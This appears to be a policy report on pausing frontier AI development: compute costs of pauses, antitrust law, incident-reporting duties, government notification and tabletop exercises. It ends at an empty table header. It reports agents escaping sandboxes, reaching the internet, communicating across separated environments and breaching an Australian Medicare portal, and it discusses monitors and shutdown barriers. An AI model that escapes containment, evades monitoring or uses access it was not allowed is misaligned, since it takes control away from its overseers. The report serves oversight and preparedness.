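Holding back a release takes the least work, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Taking a model away from existing customers is more disruptive, because they may have built software around its behavior. The replacement may also be worse in some respects. For example, moving customers from GPT-6 Astra back to GPT-5.6 Sol would give them a model that is less capable at hacking but did worse on most alignment tests. A developer should choose the fallback model for each product in advance and test it with the current safeguards.

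A pause on all research has to work through computing, because nobody can stop researchers from thinking. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the simplest version would require companies to use all their computing to serve outside customers, so they would keep earning money but couldn't train a frontier model. Their staff could still make existing models cheaper to run, and the companies might generate training data before the pause began. To close another loophole, the companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of what customers did.

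### What idle chips cost

A stopped cluster keeps costing money, because the company has already bought or rented the chips. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips and an hour on each is worth $3, though real prices vary with the chip and the contract. The cluster would cost $300,000 an hour, or $7.2 million a day, so an 11-day pause would cost about $79 million and a six-week pause about $302 million.

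Moving the chips to other work greatly reduces this. The second row of the table assumes that 70 per cent of the chips serve customers at full price, 25 per cent do safety research that the company values at half that price, and 5 per cent stay idle. These shares are close to the ones that Lifland and colleagues propose for a long slowdown.

| What the chips do for six weeks | Value lost |
|---|---|
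| Nothing | $302 million |
| Serve customers at full price, do safety research, stay partly idle | $53 million |
| The same, but customers pay only half the price | $159 million |

The third row matters because a company that suddenly offers much more computing capacity may have to cut its prices to sell it. Some training clusters are also poorly suited to handling customers' requests.

Better safeguards introduced during a pause can cost more than the pause itself. If OpenAI's new monitoring, which adds 20 per cent overhead, covered the whole hypothetical cluster, it would cost $1.44 million a day, or about $526 million a year. Leaving the cluster idle for six weeks would cost less.

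The full $302 million is only about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's market value of roughly $1.3 trillion. The larger fear is losing customers because the next model arrives late. Investors didn't seem to share that fear when Anthropic delayed a model in November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is some evidence that investors don't always punish pauses, but it doesn't show that they like them, because a share price can move for many reasons in one day.

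### The pauses of 2026

| Company and dates | What stopped | Cause | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be "Critical" in hacking | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | A few weeks | Tested safeguards, and evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
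| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Alignment and security concerns | Several weeks | – |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use of its frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Repairs, no internet access, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Permanent | – |
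| Anthropic, November to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | No incident. Time for security and alignment work | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the September incident to 2 September. But The Tribune quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on 20 September. The "2" is probably a typo for "20".

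The September pause is the best example of a short stop with clearly defined tasks. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and some found ways to communicate between environments that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the work also helped other companies.

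OpenAI wrote that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes more effort to exploit. OpenAI also judged for itself when it had done enough.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports a different reason for a delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. It had moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving over 100 more. Without such a transfer, a pause gives the same few safety researchers a little more time while other employees wait.

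Most of the conditions in the table's last column are about security, and a team can check whether it has fixed a vulnerability. But the alignment condition, being "satisfied with our progress," has no obvious finishing point. Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January, so its decision then will show how seriously it takes the condition.

### How much time each measure buys

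Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both can be true because releasing a product later can hurt a company in a race even if its research continues almost as before.

Lifland's estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, a simulation of the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research. Team members enter their own estimates of the loop's strength, and the model projects when AI will reach certain milestones. Comparing runs with and without a slowdown gives the estimated delay. Anthropic's measure has little effect because the company delayed only pretraining. Researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models with reinforcement learning, and they will have better methods when pretraining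 starts in January.

Lifland expects a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted, only as an experiment, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress.

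A waiting period can do more than delay the first use of a new model. Suppose a company's current AI lets it do two months' worth of ordinary research each month, and a new model would raise that to three. If the company has to wait 60 days to use the new model, it does four months' worth of research instead of six. The missing two months' worth takes 20 days at the new speed, so the company ends up 20 days behind. If the new model would let it do six months' worth each month, the company would end up 40 days behind. The company loses time this way with each new model, and it loses the most when AI is improving fastest.

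These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland gives the middle of a wide range of results, and assumes that the legal waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He also thinks that the model slightly underestimates the effect of Anthropic's delay. His team members' median dates for AI that fully automates software engineering run from 2027 to 2030, so they disagree about the date by far more than any of these measures would change it.

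Another model makes computing more important. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need computing. Under that assumption, if computing grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable, because it rules out a loop in which software improvements alone sustain rapid progress. If such a loop occurs, limits on computing should slow progress less, and limits on using new models for research should slow it more.

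### Rivals and China

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would gain if they cooperated. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) adds that a company that held back would lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals.

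This objection is strong against a long pause by one company but much weaker against a short one. Losing six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead, but Lifland's model suggests the real loss in capability is a few days. OpenAI stopped twice within three months and still released its most capable model in November.

The usual objection to a slowdown by all the American companies together is that China would overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this would be difficult because China depends on their progress. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, counting from public release. Without American work to learn from, they would be perhaps 13 or 14 months behind. Chinese companies learn from American models partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They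 can also wait a few months and buy the same training data much more cheaply. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

Lifland and colleagues reach a similar figure, estimating that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted completely. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because there is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps. ChinaTalk starts from an estimate that top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and uses past trends to convert that advantage into months.

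A pause also protects a lead only if nobody steals the models. American companies can't yet keep out the most capable state hackers, so if the companies race ahead, China might soon steal the results. This risk is the best argument for spending a pause on security, as Anthropic intends to do.

Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz summarizes Amodei's answer to the China objection as saying that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei seems to think that domestic measures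 can make the risk very small, whereas Lifland thinks that would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

### Antitrust law

If competition makes it hard for one developer to pause alone, rivals could agree to pause together, but this could violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) raises the same problem with a coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested.

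The companies would probably argue that their agreement protects the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would endanger public safety. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies partial protection from antitrust liability, but Congress designed it for companies that do research together, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to do less research.

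Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to a company that pauses alone, because the company hasn't made an agreement with a competitor. Every pause in the table above was one company's decision. A law that required all developers to pause would also avoid the problem, and Holland & Knight stresses the value of involving the government and perhaps getting an exemption from Congress. The Justice Department will tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, but its reviews can take months. Developers that may want a joint pause should submit a draft agreement long before they need it.

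### Research during a pause and catching up afterwards

A pause delays progress less if researchers spend it preparing for the restart. They can design experiments, collect data and find ways to use chips more efficiently, then do several weeks of planned work soon after training resumes. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting the computing used for training leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or fails, and if progress can return to roughly where it would have been without it.

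The developer controls the first condition, since after a pause it can increase the size of its runs in steps and check its safeguards at each step. The second condition depends mostly on how long the pause lasts, because companies and chipmakers keep adding hardware. An eleven-day pause adds very little, but a pause of several years could leave a huge stock of unused chips. Lifland and colleagues worry that such a stock could cause very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed.

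The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that nobody can time a complete pause well because nobody knows when the critical period will come. A pause that ends before the critical period begins might gain no time during it. He prefers adjustable limits, such as a cap on computing that rises at a rate the government can change. Lifland and colleagues reply in effect that early practice is still useful because it builds the skills and precedent for a stricter slowdown later.

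A different criticism of pausing is that alignment research needs better models, and researchers had little useful to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. That was a good argument against stopping in 2019, but a developer that pauses now would still have models whose behaviour its researchers can't yet explain, so they would have plenty to study for at least a few months. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

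### Checking that a company has stopped

People outside a company can see whether it has released a model, and customers notice when one disappears, but they can't see its training runs or what its staff use internally. OpenAI didn't give the details of its two-week halt until 18 August, after the halt had ended, so nobody outside could have checked it while it was happening. Altman had mentioned a pause in training by 30 July, but outsiders can't tell from a remark like that which runs stopped.

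Inside the company, compliance with a pause is easier to check for some activities than others. A large pretraining run occupies a big cluster for weeks, so an auditor with access to the records of which jobs ran on which chips should be able to find it. Telling whether a model helped with research is harder, because auditors would have to review what it did and decide what counts as research. Small experiments can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering work.

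Lifland and colleagues think that auditors with employee-like access would be enough to verify a pause within one country. Even staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh. They also recommend developing software that can prove which program ran on a chip without revealing the program's contents, though a domestic pause could begin without it. An agreement between countries would need more, such as devices that monitor the data moving between chips, because a government can hide computing much better than a company can. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while to convince the other that it had paused.

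Embedded evaluators are the practical way to verify a pause by one company. The developer could publish the pause's scope and start date on the first day, give the evaluators access to job records until the pause ends, and let them report any exception. METR already has broad access at Anthropic, so it may be able to confirm in January whether pretraining of the delayed model had already started.

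## Notifying governments

Governments can trace a thief who has copied a model, warn power grid operators, and ask China to restrain its companies, but only if the developer tells them in time. Embedded evaluators can't do these things, though they can confirm that the developer has stopped training the model.

### What there is to report

A developer might have four kinds of news for a government, and each is useful to different people.

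| News | Who could use it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| An incident, such as agents breaking into outside systems | The owner of the systems and its government's cybersecurity agency | Close the hole, cancel stolen passwords, look for other break-ins |
| A theft of model weights | The FBI and intelligence agencies | Trace the thief, warn other developers, prepare for attacks that use the model |
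| A capability jump without an incident | The American and British testing institutes and the EU's AI Office | Test the model, warn the agencies that defend networks or watch for biological attacks |
| A planned risky step, such as letting a new model run research on its successor | The same bodies, and the White House | Ask for a delay or more tests |

The victim of an incident may discover it on its own, as Hugging Face did. Nobody outside the company can see a capability jump or a planned step, so governments depend most on the developer for the last two rows. A US executive order of October 2023 partly covered these rows by requiring developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

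### The legal duties in December 2026

SB 53, the Californian law that also makes developers follow their own frameworks, requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these as:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury
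- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

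In the European Union, developers report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Act requires them to report any model with "high-impact capabilities", which it presumes a model has if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52 Procedure*). The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the Act also requires.

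| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Does it cover a capability jump without an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, incidents | The four kinds above | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation, for large developers | No |
| New York, incidents | The same four | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
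| Both states, summaries of risk from internal use | The calendar | Every three months, unless the developer arranges another schedule | As above | Only if the company's own risk assessment mentions it |
| EU AI Act, new models | High-impact capabilities | Two weeks after the model reaches them, or after the developer learns that it will | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It reveals that the model exists, but not a later jump in its abilities |
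| EU code, serious incidents | Disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | None in the code, but the Act's fines apply to the underlying duty | No |
| EU code, updated risk reports | The case for accepting a model's risk no longer holds, for instance because its capabilities have changed | A "reasonable" time to write the update, then five business days | As above | Yes, but only for models that already have a report, which the code requires before sale |

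None of these duties would require a developer to promptly tell a government that an unreleased model had become far more capable. The state summaries come closest, but if the model improved just after one summary, the next could be three months away, longer than the whole crisis in *AI 2027*. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could close this gap without a new law.

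Another gap is that neither state would require a report if a spy copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, unless the theft led to a death or an injury. The European code counts theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. An earlier version of New York's law, described in the National Law Review, covered the theft or escape of weights and critical failures of the controls on a model, but the final version dropped both.

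The recipients also have different powers. California's office can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't let it stop a training run. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its fines can be much larger than California's. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

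### How a nuclear plant reports within the hour

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a nuclear plant to be able to classify an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments showing that something has crossed a preset limit. The plant must be able to warn state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring the emergency, and must tell the NRC immediately after that, no later than an hour after the declaration. The NRC should therefore hear within 75 minutes of the first clear reading, whereas California allows 15 days, which is 288 times as long.

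This speed is possible because engineers did most of the thinking in advance. They decided which readings belong to which of four classes, and the class determines whom the plant's staff call and what those people do. The classes depend partly on three barriers that hold back radioactive material, which are the metal tubes around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. Operators have to work out which barriers have failed or might fail, but they don't have to know what caused a fault or estimate the chance of a meltdown.

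An AI developer could also count barriers. The last column below illustrates this with isolation from outside networks, monitoring, and the ability to shut the model down as the three barriers.

| Class | Typical trigger at a nuclear plant | Possible trigger at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | All outside power lost for 15 minutes | An agent tries to escape and every barrier holds |
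| Alert | Fuel tubes or cooling system damaged or at risk | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Site area emergency | Any two barriers lost or at risk | An agent is outside and staff can't see what it is doing |
| General emergency | Two barriers lost, and the third lost or at risk | Staff also can't be sure of stopping it |

OpenAI staff noticed in late May 2026 that agents had reached the internet without permission. Under this scheme, they would have declared an alert that day without having to guess the agents' goals. The developer could call a testing institute and the owner of any affected system after declaring an alert, and also call the national cybersecurity agency after declaring a site area emergency.

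The United States adopted its system of preset emergency classes after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when the plant took about three hours to declare an emergency and almost four to reach the NRC. Preset classes don't guarantee speed, because staff still have to notice the reading and believe it. They would also help little with a suspicion about a model's aims, but they could more easily cover a jump in capability. The developer could agree to tell the testing institutes on the day it gives a model its highest risk rating, whether or not it plans to release the model.

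### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a private statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while searching for answers during an evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI emailed the Australian government at a publicly listed address on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

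The Australian government was slow as well. According to documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the email went unread at first and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. New York will require each large developer to name three people whom officials can contact. Developers also need governments to give them a named official, a deputy and a phone number that somebody answers at night.

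Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said the company's response was "not good enough". He explains in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they treated the agents' intrusion as a software flaw.

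OpenAI says no personal health records were involved, so the breach probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident in California or New York. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) notes that Australia might never have found out without OpenAI's email. The Australian government is now considering mandatory reporting, which Kwon said OpenAI would support because it would set clear expectations.

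Kwon concluded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI credits real-time monitoring of models in training, so the faster notice also depended on faster detection. The European code already allows for partial information. The first report needs only basic facts such as the dates, the harm and the model involved, and the company records whatever it doesn't yet know. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to MLex (2025), and a developer could fill in much of it before an incident.

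### Channels and agreements that can exist beforehand

Leading AI developers already have working contacts with the American and British governments. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to new models before and after release. The British institute, AISI, tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch. These contacts can work quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in one of OpenAI's agents and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

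Neither institute can block a release or a training run. Chatham House, a London policy institute, proposes giving such bodies a formal role in crises because they already have agreements with developers and experience of testing models together. Until then, a developer that phones CAISI about a dangerous model will reach people who understand the problem but have to persuade someone else to act.

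After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with regular talks. Axios reported that the two sides had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue. In its statement, China called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

The channel could help if an American company's escaped agents broke into a Chinese ministry, which might look like an attack by the American government. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis served a similar purpose in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet Union that the American planes heading towards the ship were going to help it. But the American government can explain an incident to China only if it knows about it. If the Medicare portal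 had been Chinese, the American government might have been unable to explain the incident for 12 weeks.

Governments can also draft agreements before they need them. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before other countries were willing to sign. Chatham House recommends settling a draft's scope and main obligations early, including parts that negotiators can add or remove to suit the crisis, and relying on existing enforcement bodies. It also suggests agreeing on "red lines" that activate a protocol when crossed, as preset limits do at a nuclear plant.

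Kigali is an imperfect comparison, because countries negotiated it over years rather than days. A draft could still save time on definitions, which are slow to negotiate and familiar to developers. A developer could offer text on what counts as an escaped model, what a pause covers, and which records would prove that it had paused.

### Leaks, over-reporting and politics

Every official who receives a report might leak it. News of a security flaw could help attackers, and news of a capability jump could lead rivals to speed up. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records laws and limit access to the summaries of internal use, but these rules can't stop an official from talking to a journalist. A developer can reduce the harm by limiting the first notice to the type of event, the systems at risk and a person to call, and sending the technical details later through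 a secure channel.

Another worry is that officials will receive too many reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* examines the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Three of the act's four triggers require no harm. They cover unauthorized access to weights, deception to get around controls, and loss of control. Under the paper's interpretation, every escape from a test environment would need a federal report, and such environments always leak. An important report could get lost among hundreds of trivial ones, but narrower triggers would have missed the Medicare breach. The nuclear system handles this by requiring little for its lowest class of event and letting plants withdraw mistaken reports. The European code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report and states that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

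Political interference is harder to guard against. Officials might ignore a warning, as Trump's "hoax" remark suggests, demand the model for the military, or use the report against a company they dislike. State law offers limited protection because SB 53 excludes harm from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The public may therefore learn least about the models the government is using.

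Chatham House wants any emergency powers to have preset triggers, judicial limits and strict transparency. A developer can also tell two bodies that don't answer to the same leader, such as CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, so that neither can suppress the report unnoticed. Telling both makes a leak more likely, and American law may restrict what a company can tell a foreign government about a model with military uses. The company's lawyers should settle that question in advance, because AISI may be the one that responds.

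## Rehearsing the decisions

A developer can draft its notices, set its triggers and name its deputies, and still discover during a crisis that these don't work together. Rehearsal can reveal such problems beforehand, when less is at stake. It also gives leaders practice at halting work, which matters if Staw and colleagues are right that people under threat fall back on the response they know best. Developers launch models several times a year but have little experience of halting work. According to Fortune, OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer of 2026 was the first time it had paused any part of its development over safety.

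### Tabletop exercises, wargames and live drills

A tabletop exercise is a meeting in which people play roles, often their own jobs, and talk through a hypothetical emergency. A facilitator describes the situation, asks what each player would do, and hands out new pieces of information, called injects, at planned times. Notetakers write down the decisions and the reasons for them. Afterwards the group reviews what went wrong, and the organizers write an after-action report, which should name someone to fix each problem.

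A wargame adds an opponent. Two or more sides make moves against each other, and an umpire, rules or dice determine the result. Wargames suit questions about rivals, such as what a competitor would do if it learned that a developer had paused.

In a live drill, people carry out the action, so a stop order ends real jobs running on the developer's machines. In a tabletop exercise, a player can say "we shut down the agents" and move on without learning that the only engineer who knows how to do it is on a flight.

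### What the AI exercises found

Most published exercises on AI crises put the players in government. Only some let anyone play the company that has to decide whether to stop.

| Exercise | Whom the players represent | What happens | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | The US president's senior security advisers | A deadly cyberattack turns out to come from AI agents that nobody controls | 4 in 2025 |
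| Two Moonshots | The same | China starts a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year, then an American company claims to have built it | 6 by October 2025 |
| Societal Warfare | The same | China exploits anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | 7 from June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Intelligence Rising | Governments and AI companies | Rivals compete over AI for about ten years | At least 43 |
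| AI Futures Project's exercise | Company leaders, governments and the AI systems themselves | AI comes to automate AI research | About 25 by April 2025 |
| US cybersecurity agency's exercises | Their own organizations | An AI system has a security incident | 2 in 2024 |

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, designed the top three. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of runs in all. Rich Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

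The best-documented scenario is Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session for 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. The second turn is set a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that are spreading around the world and taking over factories. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first response in hindsight.

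The players' choices depended on whom they blamed, and the best responses to different culprits conflicted. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilize against it, but if the agents were acting alone, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They found some steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might control. A developer could look for such steps too. When OpenAI's staff saw hacking inside their own network in June 2026, cutting off the hacking test's network access would have made sense whether the cause was the test, an intruder or a runaway agent.

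All four groups wanted to shut down the affected systems but doubted that the government could do it. They also wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis. These findings are useful for identifying what is missing, but they are weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would choose. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior, and only seven had held the most senior government posts. One group of 12 included nine junior analysts and no senior official.

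In the game described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. That depended on what each of them meant by artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted faster and riskier action. In a real crisis, a developer's leaders could lose an hour to the same confusion over a phrase like "dramatic acceleration".

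Leaks may also do more damage than executives expect. Players in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* thought hostile propaganda about AI worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* combines 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, and one of its scenarios is about business and civil society.

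Intelligence Rising is closer to a wargame. Drawing on their memory of dozens of games, three senior facilitators concluded that players usually race to collect researchers, computing power and data, and that cutting off a rival's chip supply slows AI down without stopping it and makes conflict more likely. Running the games also left them more worried about a military clash over AI. The most dramatic sessions may have shaped their recollections. The AI Futures Project used its exercise to help write *AI 2027*, so the story's 6–4 vote is partly based on watching people argue in those roles. The project doesn't seem to have published the results of each run.

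*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held with companies, federal agencies and foreign partners to learn what they would need to tell each other. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook based on the lessons, which companies can use. Sharing information under it is voluntary.

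Developers also rehearse in private. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or power. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises", and Anthropic declined to comment. Much of this planning concerns what to tell Congress. Preparing for the aftermath is worthwhile, but a developer also needs to rehearse the decision that might prevent the catastrophe. No frontier developer appears to have published a drill of its own pause procedure.

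### Whether rehearsal helps

Researchers can't run controlled trials of disasters, so they mostly measure something easier than performance in a real one. Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies of how hospitals train staff for mass casualties. Drills made staff familiar with the procedures and exposed weak points, such as communications and the flow of patients, but the studies were too limited to show how much the training improved a real response. After the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed hospital staff who had treated the victims. Those who had taken part in an exercise beforehand felt better prepared, but this doesn't show that they performed better.

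The evidence is stronger for the review after the exercise. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples and found that people who held a structured debrief did about 25 per cent better on average than those who didn't. Most of them could then repeat a similar task. Leaders in a critical period may never get that chance, but they can repeat the exercise, so the review deserves a good share of the time.

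### Exercises that foresaw the problem

In July 2004 more than 250 officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to respond to an invented hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, the storm pushed water over the levees, flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. The officials spent eight days drafting plans for rescue, shelter and medical care. Money then ran short, and organizers postponed some of the follow-up workshops. The transport plans were among those still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and tens of thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome and the convention centre for buses. Rescue crews did use some of the finished plans.

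Crimson Contagion, an exercise the US health department ran from January to August 2019, simulated a flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October described shortages of masks and ventilators and confusion over which agency was in charge. The same problems appeared in the spring of 2020. The United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case about three months after the draft, so even a determined government could have fixed only some of them.

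In an exercise the year before the Manchester Arena bombing, one police duty officer became overloaded and failed to keep the other emergency services informed. The same thing happened on the night of the attack, and fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena.

In all three cases the exercise exposed faults that the organization didn't fix in time. To prevent this, federal rules require American nuclear plants to hold a full emergency exercise every two years and correct any weakness it reveals. A developer could give each fault an owner and a deadline, report overdue repairs to the board, and put the same fault into the next exercise to test the repair. Some repairs, such as correcting a wrong phone number, take a minute. Others, such as testing a fallback model for every product, take months, so a developer that holds its first exercise after capabilities have jumped will be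 in the position of the American health department in late 2019, with known faults and too little time to fix them.

### Why the outcome isn't a forecast

Planners choose what happens in an exercise, so the ending partly reflects their own opinion. Every Robot Insurgency group faced rogue agents in the second turn because the organizers wrote it that way, which is no evidence that rogue agents are likely. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Pam's planners assumed that only about a third of residents would leave before the storm, and they estimated 60,000 deaths. At least 80 per cent left before Katrina, which killed more than 1,000 people in Louisiana. Pam's list of problems was still largely right.

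In a rehearsal, the players' choices are better evidence of how a crisis might unfold than the script is. Kesten Green (2005) tested several ways to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, which he disguised so that participants wouldn't recognize them. Groups of students who acted out the parties' roles reached the actual outcome 62 per cent of the time. Game theorists who read the same descriptions were right 32 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 28 per cent expected from guessing. Acting out a conflict seems to reveal pressures that are hard to imagine alone. But Green's players had a short list of possible outcomes and were acting out conflicts that had really happened, and nobody has a comparable record for AI crises.

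Using only a few groups also limits what an exercise can show. If all four groups make the same choice, the share of similar groups that would make it could still be as low as 47 per cent, because at that rate four groups would all make that choice about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

### A half-day exercise for a developer

The exercise below takes four hours and about ten players. The players should be the people who would make the real decisions, with their deputies taking their place in every other session. The facilitator should be someone whose job doesn't depend on the chief executive. Helpers play the auditor, the rival, a journalist and a government official. Players may use only the company's real policies and contact lists. The script should stay on paper or on a computer that the company's AI agents can't reach, since a misaligned model could learn from it how its developer plans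 to respond.

| Time | New information | What the players must decide |
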